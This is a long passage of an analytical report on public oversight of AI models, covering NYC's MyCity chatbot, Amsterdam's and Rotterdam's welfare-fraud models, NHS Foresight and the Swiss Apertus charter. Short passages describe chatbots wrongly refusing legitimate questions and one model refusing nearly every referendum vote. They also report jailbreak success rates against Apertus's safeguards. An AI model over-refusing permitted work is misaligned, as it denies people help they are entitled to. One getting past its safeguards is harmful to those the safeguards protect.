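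*MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models could write the conclusion of a review of several medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when both were given the studies. A hospital may therefore get most of the benefit of specialist training by giving a general model the relevant documents. The answer would also be easier to verify, because a doctor could check it against the same documents.

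### New York City's MyCity chatbot

A developer can also leave the model general and narrow only the interface, as New York City did with a chatbot meant to explain the city's rules to business owners. The city launched it in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, a website for public services, and built it on Microsoft's cloud platform.

In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked the chatbot about those rules and compared its answers with the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the mistakes. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

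As with DeepMind's hurricane model, this check required neither the weights nor the training data. Answers about business rules are also easier to check than medical ones, because a written law often settles which answer is right. But the narrow interface had not made the answers reliable.

The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, as THE CITY (2024) reported. It also improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

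The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined the chatbot again in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot first replied that it had no information and was limited to city government, but it gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. It could answer a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The restriction to city topics therefore blocked legitimate questions, and the auditors worried that people who speak English as a second language would be most affected.

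The city replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors said the city had divided by the wrong number of questions, and they calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. From these ratings, the auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while the city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, since unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating and users who left no rating may not have noticed a mistake.

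The auditors recommended structured testing for flaws. The city said it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and called the chatbot "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had read the reporters' work and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, nearly two years after the reporters first published its mistakes.

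## Does public control let outsiders inspect a model and stop it?

New York City controlled its chatbot but took nearly two years to shut it down after reporters published its mistakes. Amsterdam was quicker with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city built the model itself, tried it on live applications in 2023 and dropped it that November. It also gave reporters the code, several versions of the model and results from real cases, so outsiders know unusually well what went wrong.

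### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials began designing the Smart Check model in 2019 to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. They expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

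Smart Check would take over only the caseworker's first look at an application. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid information such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

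They chose a type of model that people can read, called an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = g(f₁(assets) + f₂(earlier benefits) + … + f₁₅(last input))

The function g turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the model can see how much a given amount of savings raises or lowers the score.

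The training data was a bigger problem. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, in which city employees had decided who was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the "worth investigating" label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

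Unlike a weather model, which learns from measurements, Smart Check learned from the judgements of the department that would use it. Such judgements can be badly skewed. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Dutch human rights institute, gives the example of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Its staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. A model trained on those choices would probably learn to do the same.

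### The people it would score objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. After three meetings, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

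The council's advice led officials to remove age and several other variables that might have introduced bias into the model. But they went ahead with the project, and the council had no power to stop them. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development and notes that the Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

Amsterdam's elected city council also had little say at first. Its members heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

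Survey evidence suggests why the recipients' view deserved more weight. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes research with more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain, who chose between slower decisions by officials and faster, less accurate ones by AI. People on benefits were more sceptical of AI than others were. People not on benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. The survey was about AI deciding on benefits, which Smart Check did not do, but it's still a reason to ask recipients instead of assuming officials or voters can speak for them.

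### Four ways to measure the same bias

Before putting Smart Check into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had not given the model anyone's gender or nationality, so other inputs must have carried some of that information.

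The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, however. These are the original model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
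| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

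The measures conflict because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that investigators considered about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating.

A simpler example shows how this happens. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 applications in group A and 20 in group B contain errors. In each group, a model catches 80% of the applications with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

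| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 5 of 45 = 11% | 8 of 24 = 33% |

People with correct applications run the same risk of being flagged in either group, so the model looks fair by that measure. But a flag is three times as likely to be wrong in group B as in group A. To lower group B's rate to group A's 11% and still catch 16 errors, the model could wrongly flag only two people in group B. People with correct applications would then run a 2.5% risk of being flagged in group B and a 10% risk in group A. Amsterdam uses a third measure, the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, which is 5% in group A and 8% in group B under the original model.

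In general, if p is the base rate, t the share of errors the model catches and f the share of correct applications it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp)

When t and f are the same for both groups but p is not, this share must differ between them. Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The model could satisfy both measures by catching only 10 of the 50 errors in group A. Both groups would then have a 10% risk, and 33% of the flags in each would be wrong, but few people would consider that an improvement.

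These measures also don't determine whether a model is lawful. Weerts explains that Dutch law can allow a rule that disadvantages one group if the aim is legitimate and the rule is suitable and necessary to achieve it. A court has to judge in context whether a rule meets those conditions.

### The correction and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some examples count more than others. Among past applicants whom investigators had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining applicants. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, so the model was less likely to treat inputs related to nationality as warning signs.

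In tests, this worked. The model now wrongly flagged about equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal testing showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the model had become less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, similarly warned that a model that is fair to migrants on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

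The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was supposed to lead to fewer investigations, but it flagged more people than before and was hardly any better at finding applications with errors. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had found the opposite biases in the first version.

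Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra flags came from a cut-off that was too low. Suspicious cases were so common in the training data that the model predicted too many of them. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but it would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' version is easier to check, because they published their code and the totals that the city gave them. But the pilot was a weak test for either side because, as Lighthouse Reports notes, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

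The city may also have been right to call the bias result inconclusive. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to doubt that the correction had worked, but only moderate evidence of a new bias against women.

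### Who stopped it, and why

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. He admitted that the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council agreed to end the project permanently on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

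Groot Wassink had reason to expect criticism. A few years earlier, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, and the whole cabinet resigned over it in 2021. This somewhat supports Schneier and Sanders's view that voters have power over public bodies. But that power worked through an official's fear of scandal. The Participation Council had already asked for the same decision 20 months earlier.

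Openness contributed less to the decision than one might expect. City staff themselves found the original bias and, during the pilot, signs of a new one. The reporters confirmed these findings and discovered the unfairness to parents, but they published in June 2025, long after the project had ended. Being able to read the model did not help much either. Its 15 inputs and their curves look fairly harmless, and the bias became visible only when someone compared the flags with the results of investigations for each group.

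Openness did not make the model fair, and when Amsterdam stopped it, the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but never corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this the difficult part of the decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

Some critics think that no amount of testing could justify such a model. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, and wants public bodies to stop using it in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Weerts is less certain. She calls this a difficult question in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, but points out that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened. Amsterdam's reweighted model fits her point, since it passed the test on old applications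 but had problems with new ones.

### Rotterdam: the same right, two years of waiting

Reporters got Smart Check's documents almost immediately after a public records request in January 2023. The same kind of request had taken them nearly two years in Rotterdam.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, so nobody could easily see why someone received a particular score. By the city's own assessment, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

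Rotterdam handed over the code, a list of variables and eventually the model itself. It refused to share the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The source code of the web page containing the charts included the real data, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident.

The reporters then scored each person in the data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with everything else unchanged. They tested the other inputs in similar ways. The model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people who struggled with Dutch. Rotterdam had written a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

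In Rotterdam, the reporters had the model, the code and the data, but not the results they needed to tell how often the model was wrong about each group. In Amsterdam, they never saw an individual record, but they got totals of right and wrong flags for eight demographic groups. Those totals were more useful for judging fairness than Rotterdam's leaked data.

Rotterdam suspended its model in mid-2021, after the city's own assessments found bias it couldn't remove. The reporters received the model more than a year later. So officials in both cities stopped their models before outsiders had finished inspecting them.

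Lighthouse Reports had contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access. France's social security agency told Lighthouse that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. All these bodies are public, so public ownership alone doesn't make a model easy to inspect.

### Foresight: a model that outsiders can't download

Foresight learns to predict what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained it on records of about 57 million people in England, after testing an earlier version on data from two NHS trusts. The records, stripped of names and other direct identifiers, ran from November 2018 to the end of 2023 and covered events such as hospital admissions and Covid vaccinations. The NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified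 patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced the project on 7 May 2025 and emphasised that both the model and the data stay under NHS control.

NHS England strictly controls access to the model. Researchers need approval to work in its Secure Data Environment, and nobody can reach the model from outside. NHS staff check all results before the results leave the environment, to make sure that no patient can be identified from them. Members of the public helped review and approve the research.

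Within a month, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had been unaware that researchers were training Foresight, an AI model, on GP records collected to study Covid-19. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

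NHS England told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that the work had a data sharing agreement, which a group advising on behalf of GPs had reviewed. If so, one group of doctors' representatives had seen the agreement while another knew nothing about the model. The agreement also limited the project to Covid-related research, and a model that predicts heart attacks and new diagnoses in general is at best an unusual example of such research.

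It is unclear whether the project has resumed. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a post by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, says that a flagship model has been called a success without evidence in its preprint. The group appears to mean Foresight. This is an opponent's verdict, and the model's predictions may yet prove useful, but it suggests that the project has not settled the argument.

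GPs could stop Foresight without seeing its weights or knowing how accurate it was. Their influence comes partly from the law, which gives each GP practice control of its own patients' records and makes it accountable for how it shares them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Ali also describes a proposal to move some of that control from clinicians to politicians. If that happens, the next Foresight might have a single public owner and one fewer group able to object.

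### What controlled access can replace

Nobody can publish the records of 57 million patients, so outsiders need another way to check a model like Foresight. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes one that Amsterdam tried. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records with reporters, so the reporters wrote their own tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only the totals. As far as the reporters know, no government had done this before. NHS England could in principle do the same for a hospital that wanted to know how often Foresight misses heart attacks in women.

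Controlled access of this kind can replace publication fairly well when the claim is about behaviour. Outsiders can learn how often a model is wrong and for whom, which is usually what they most want to know about weather or welfare models. It works less well for claims about provenance. The reporters had to trust that Amsterdam had run their tests properly and had not invented the results. They saw no sign of invented results, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some of its figures differed from those in its earlier bias report.

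A public body could reduce this problem with little effort. If Amsterdam had published a hash of its data files when it trained the model, an inspector with access to the building could later have confirmed that the files had not changed. An independent auditor could also run the tests inside the secure environment, so outsiders would no longer depend on the developer for the results.

Controlled access also limits who can inspect the training data. A few approved people will mostly find what they set out to find. Outsiders discovered the test questions in Soofi S's training data because anyone could search it. The same limit applies to the licensed news articles used to train some national language models.

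It cannot replace telling people what their data is for. A public body can publish a list of the datasets used in a model, why it collected them and who approved their use, without revealing any patient records. The GPs lacked this information. The list is useful only if it is accurate. In July 2026, NHS England admitted that its paperwork on another system, the Federated Data Platform, did not disclose that staff of the American company Palantir could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*).

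### Legal rights over public and private models

Outsiders have several legal ways to find out about a public body's model. Anyone can file a freedom of information request, audit offices can examine the model without an invitation, and registers are supposed to list it so that citizens know it exists. These methods have all worked at times, but not reliably.

Audit offices can find serious faults, but they can't always get them fixed. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that what parents told their advisers might be used in fraud investigations, because agency staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December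 2026 and had not put it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

Being in the register doesn't guarantee much either. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data the model used and correctly marks it as out of use. But the entry still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups "more equally" than caseworkers on almost every sensitive characteristic and is better at choosing whom to investigate. It doesn't explain why the city stopped using the model.

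A public body can also keep an unwelcome finding to itself. In October 2026, journalists revealed that the fraud unit of UWV, another Dutch benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The agency's board had known of an internal analysis of this since December 2025, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). People made these decisions, not a model, but the board would have had the same reasons to stay quiet about a biased algorithm. After the journalists' report, the responsible minister called for an investigation and told the agency to act.

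Outsiders have fewer rights when the developer is private. A freedom of information request generally covers only what a public body holds, and Lighthouse Reports mentions proprietary code as a common obstacle even when a government is the customer. Rotterdam could hand over the model Accenture helped build because the city had the files. A public hospital that buys its discharge-summary tool as an online service may have only the contract to hand over.

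Some laws also apply to private users and developers. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a bias audit before using AI to screen staff. The EU's AI Act, which governments are introducing in stages, provides for the registration of high-risk systems with the European Commission. Both laws apply based on a model's use or risk, so they can cover private systems that freedom of information laws don't. But registration can fail as it did in the Netherlands, and bias auditors have to choose among the measures that gave conflicting results for Smart Check.

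For most other purposes, access to a private model depends on a contract. A hospital can ask for the right to run its own tests, see error rates for different groups of patients, send in an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and receive notice of every update. These terms could give it better access than Lighthouse Reports got in Rotterdam, and much sooner. But patients and reporters wouldn't see the results unless, before signing, the hospital also negotiated the right to publish them.

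## Whose values does a public model follow?

The team behind Apertus published a written standard for the model's values, the Swiss AI Charter. Experiments can at least partly show whether Apertus follows it, but whether the Swiss public has reason to accept it depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Whether a model follows a charter is independent of whether the public agreed to it, so even a charter that voters approved in a referendum could have no effect on the model.

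### What the charter asks for

Members of the Apertus team drafted the charter themselves. Version 1.0, from August 2025, is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism.

Much of the text would suit any chatbot. The model should put accuracy before style, refuse harmful requests and make clear that it is an AI. Other clauses are more specific to Switzerland and more open to dispute. Under Article 7, the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Someone who wants to introduce a large national wealth tax or abolish a ministry could reasonably call that a political position.

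The charter also fits some uses badly. Under Article 6, the model should offer educational background instead of advice for a specific case, but a discharge summary is largely such advice. A hospital's instructions to the model would have to override that clause. The team's recommended instructions for chatbots include a summary of the charter, but anyone who runs Apertus can delete that summary. Anyone testing Apertus's values should therefore report which instructions the model had.

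### How another model scored the answers

The team applied the charter only to controversial questions. For everything else it used an existing reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. To find the controversial questions, the team tried four language models, each with four sets of instructions. The best combination was right 73.4% of the time. If the sorting missed a controversial question, that question would go to the existing reward model, which was not trained on the charter.

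Several models then answered each controversial question in the voices of different personas, one of them based on the charter, and Apertus wrote ten more answers. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received the whole charter, a question and an answer, and had to reply with a number from 1 to 9 and no explanation. The team averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that Qwen gave each one:

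score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

If Qwen gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score was 7.4. Qwen also compared the five best answers in pairs. Training then used each answer's rank:

reward = share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher

An answer that matched or beat seven of the ten received a reward of 0.7, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely. Because only the ranking counted, inflating every score equally would have done no harm, but a judge that consistently scored one kind of answer higher would have made Apertus more likely to produce that kind.

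The article *Apertus*, from the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), quotes the head of a Swiss AI institute as saying that the team wanted answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy and that someone checks them for this. In the charter training, the language model Qwen did the checking. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, confirms that the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback".

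The team tested its judge, Qwen, but not on values. It told Qwen to make good answers worse over several rounds by adding obvious wrong facts, contradictions or typing errors, then checked whether Qwen's scores put the versions in the right order. This is decent evidence that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it can distinguish a neutral account of an immigration referendum from a slightly slanted one. The test was also easier than it should have been, because Qwen was looking for flaws it had written itself.

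Models can be poor judges even when they have a detailed marking scheme. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a marker of other models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although GPT-4o had the criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher marks than the human examiners and barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. It roughly agreed with the examiners about style and language, but missed many of the legal weaknesses they had found. A judge's failure to tell good answers from bad ones would matter in training like Apertus's, though its high marks would not.

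Schlag's presentation describes using a variety of strong open-weight models as judges, which suggests that the team no longer relies on Qwen alone. Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models with Swiss politicians on a political questionnaire. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). On political questions, a panel of models may therefore be closer to a single judge than to a panel of people.

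### Does Apertus follow its charter?

The benchmarks that Hernández-Cano and colleagues used after training include no general measure of how closely Apertus follows the charter. Some of the safety tests bear on Article 4, which requires the model to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard test, the larger Apertus model failed on 10.3% of plainly worded harmful requests and 36.2% of requests disguised to get around its safeguards. EuroLLM-22B failed on 5.3% and 8.5%. The Apertus team chose not to pursue resistance to such tricks because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. That choice is defensible, but it means the model often falls short of its own charter.

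The team also used Qwen again to derive a set of tests directly from Article 4. Qwen listed the kinds of harm the article covers, invented scenarios and wrote the questions. If Qwen overlooked something in the charter, that could therefore have affected both the training and the tests. The set contains no legitimate requests, so it would not show whether a model refuses too much.

Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says that Apertus 1.5 follows the charter more closely, but gives no figures. Public AI distributes the model, so it has a reason to be positive. But outsiders can now check the claim, because Xu and colleagues published the smaller model's weights from before and after its charter training. Anyone can ask both versions the same controversial questions and have people compare the answers with the charter without knowing which version wrote them. The team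 also released the scored answers from its preference training, so researchers can rescore them with human judges or other models. Few private developers release the material needed for these checks.

The result could still depend heavily on the questions. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left. Nine leading models then voted on 48 real referendums after reading a summary from the official booklet. One refused almost every time, and the other eight mostly agreed with the centre. On the questionnaire, these eight were on average 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party, but on the referendums they were 22 points closer to the Centre party. How far left a model was on the questionnaire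 did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

Some models' votes also varied with the language used. GPT-5.4's votes were 98% consistent across German, French, Italian and Romansh, while those of Mistral's model were 50% consistent. Barmettler did not include Apertus, but it would be an obvious model to test this way because its charter calls for consistent reasoning and respect for linguistic diversity.

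Grok voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral's model on 83%, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A model that followed the clause about steady, careful steps too literally might do the same.

### Did the Swiss public have a say?

The public took part in the charter through a survey about the finished text. The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online research platform and a university laboratory, and used the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Each person read the 11 articles and said how far chatbots should follow them.

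Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, although the figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Both averages exclude people who were neutral or unsure. Agreement is about 91% when they are included.

High agreement was likely, though, because respondents judged each article as a whole and had no rival text to compare it with. Someone who liked Article 7's fair presentation of viewpoints but disliked its preference for gradual change had to give a single answer. In a separate task, people ranked sound reasoning as the most important article and placed preventing harm and human control high on the list. Collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss article, was among the lowest. The survey is therefore better evidence that people want an accurate and safe chatbot than that they want a particularly Swiss one.

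In November 2025, a more thorough public debate took place at EPFL, one of the universities that built Apertus. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to take part. A weighted lottery selected 40 of the volunteers, with a range of ages, education levels and political views, and they met for four days.

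The assembly wanted AI to respect human rights and "Swiss values", such as neutrality, democracy and peace. It also asked for lasting funding for research, including Apertus, and for an independent body to audit AI. Its report does not mention the charter. The 40 participants could have debated the disputed clauses, but the organisers had asked them to consider the much broader topic of AI in Swiss society.

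Trust in universities may explain why the researchers met so little resistance. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 57% had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But people can trust researchers without having agreed to their choices. Sanders and Schneier report that the team has promised a democratic process to revise the charter.

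### Asking the public before training

In 2023 Anthropic, a private company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions, merged similar ones and turned them into a charter. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own charter.

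Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's text and another on its own text. The two did about equally well on language and maths tests and had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test. The effect is modest, but neither the Swiss survey nor the citizens' assembly provides a measured effect. Anthropic still decided what to do with the result, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the charter for its Claude 3 models.

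Taiwan's digital ministry has worked with the same non-profit on what it calls alignment assemblies. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to reflect the population. They met online in small groups to discuss how to handle false information and AI-generated fraud, and the government drew on their views for an anti-fraud law that year.

The assembly therefore influenced AI policy more clearly than it influenced a model. A different part of the government, the National Science and Technology Council, develops Taiwan's public language model, TAIDE. The council adapted the first versions from Meta's Llama models to suit Taiwan's language and culture. There seems to be no published test of whether the assemblies changed TAIDE's answers.

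| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Measured effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss charter survey | 163 | Rated and ranked finished articles | None reported |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | 40, after a survey of 734 | Wrote 20 proposals on AI policy | None; the charter was not on the agenda |
| Anthropic's public charter | About 1,000 | Wrote and voted on possible rules | Less bias, similar ability and political leanings |
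| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | About 450 | Discussed fraud and false information | None reported |

These cases suggest that public ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for public input. However, the law could require a public owner to consult people and explain why it rejected their proposals, whereas Anthropic chose to consult the public and was free to stop.

### When a government sets the values

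A state that owns a model may align it with the government of the day instead of the public. Apertus has some protection against this because its scientists are independent of politicians, but that independence also gives voters less influence over the model. If elected politicians controlled the charter, Apertus would be more accountable, but a government could also more easily shape it to serve its own purposes.

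A government can set detailed rules for a model's values without owning the model, as China has done. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power. A technical standard from 2024 turns these rules into tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

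This is a more specific check on whether a model follows prescribed values than anything the Apertus team has published about its charter. But it does not show that Chinese citizens agreed to those values, and they have little opportunity to campaign against them.

In July 2025 President Trump used the US government's power as a customer, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. It applies only to models that agencies buy, though a company may prefer not to maintain a separate version for the government. In Barmettler's results, the same models looked left-wing on one test and centrist on another, which suggests that an official who chooses the test can largely decide which models count as neutral.

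Researchers disagree about how much a model's origin matters. Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions were. They concluded that models reflect the ideology of their creators. Barmettler summarises this line of work as showing that Chinese models were more favourable to centralised government and Western ones to liberal democracy. However, Barmettler found no link between a model's country of origin and its position on the Swiss questionnaire. Both results could be right, because Chinese censors care about how a model describes a Chinese dissident but not about its views on the Swiss minimum wage. The doubts about language models as judges also apply to Buyl and colleagues' study, since the models rated their own descriptions.

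This matters for Apertus because Alibaba, which made its original judge, Qwen, has to follow the Chinese rules at home. Nothing suggests that Qwen scored Swiss answers in line with Chinese policy, and Barmettler's finding is mildly reassuring. But the team could check this by having judge models from several countries score the same answers, especially on questions about protest, censorship or Taiwan.

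A government can also influence models it has no authority over. Waight and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state media in open collections of Chinese-language training text. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, it gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. The training experiment is the strongest evidence because it shows that the text itself can cause the change.

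In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, released a small language model that named Xi Jinping as its country's leader. A researcher had taken instruction data from mainland China, converted it to the characters used in Taiwan, and fine-tuned the model on it. The academy withdrew the model within days. It owned the model and did not want to promote Beijing's views, but the model learned them from the training data.

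### When publication makes steering visible

Supporters of open public models can reply that a published charter and dataset at least let people see how a developer steers a model. The Swiss charter supports this to some extent, since anyone can read its clause about gradual change, object to it and propose another. A company that gave its model the same preference in an internal document would not have to defend it publicly.

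But a charter shows only part of how a developer shapes a model's values. The Apertus team also chose which questions counted as controversial, which models wrote the candidate answers and which model judged them. A government could publish a neutral charter and then choose a judge model that scores answers loyal to the government as neutral. Outsiders could detect this only if the developer also named the judge model and published its instructions and the scored answers, as the Apertus team has largely done.

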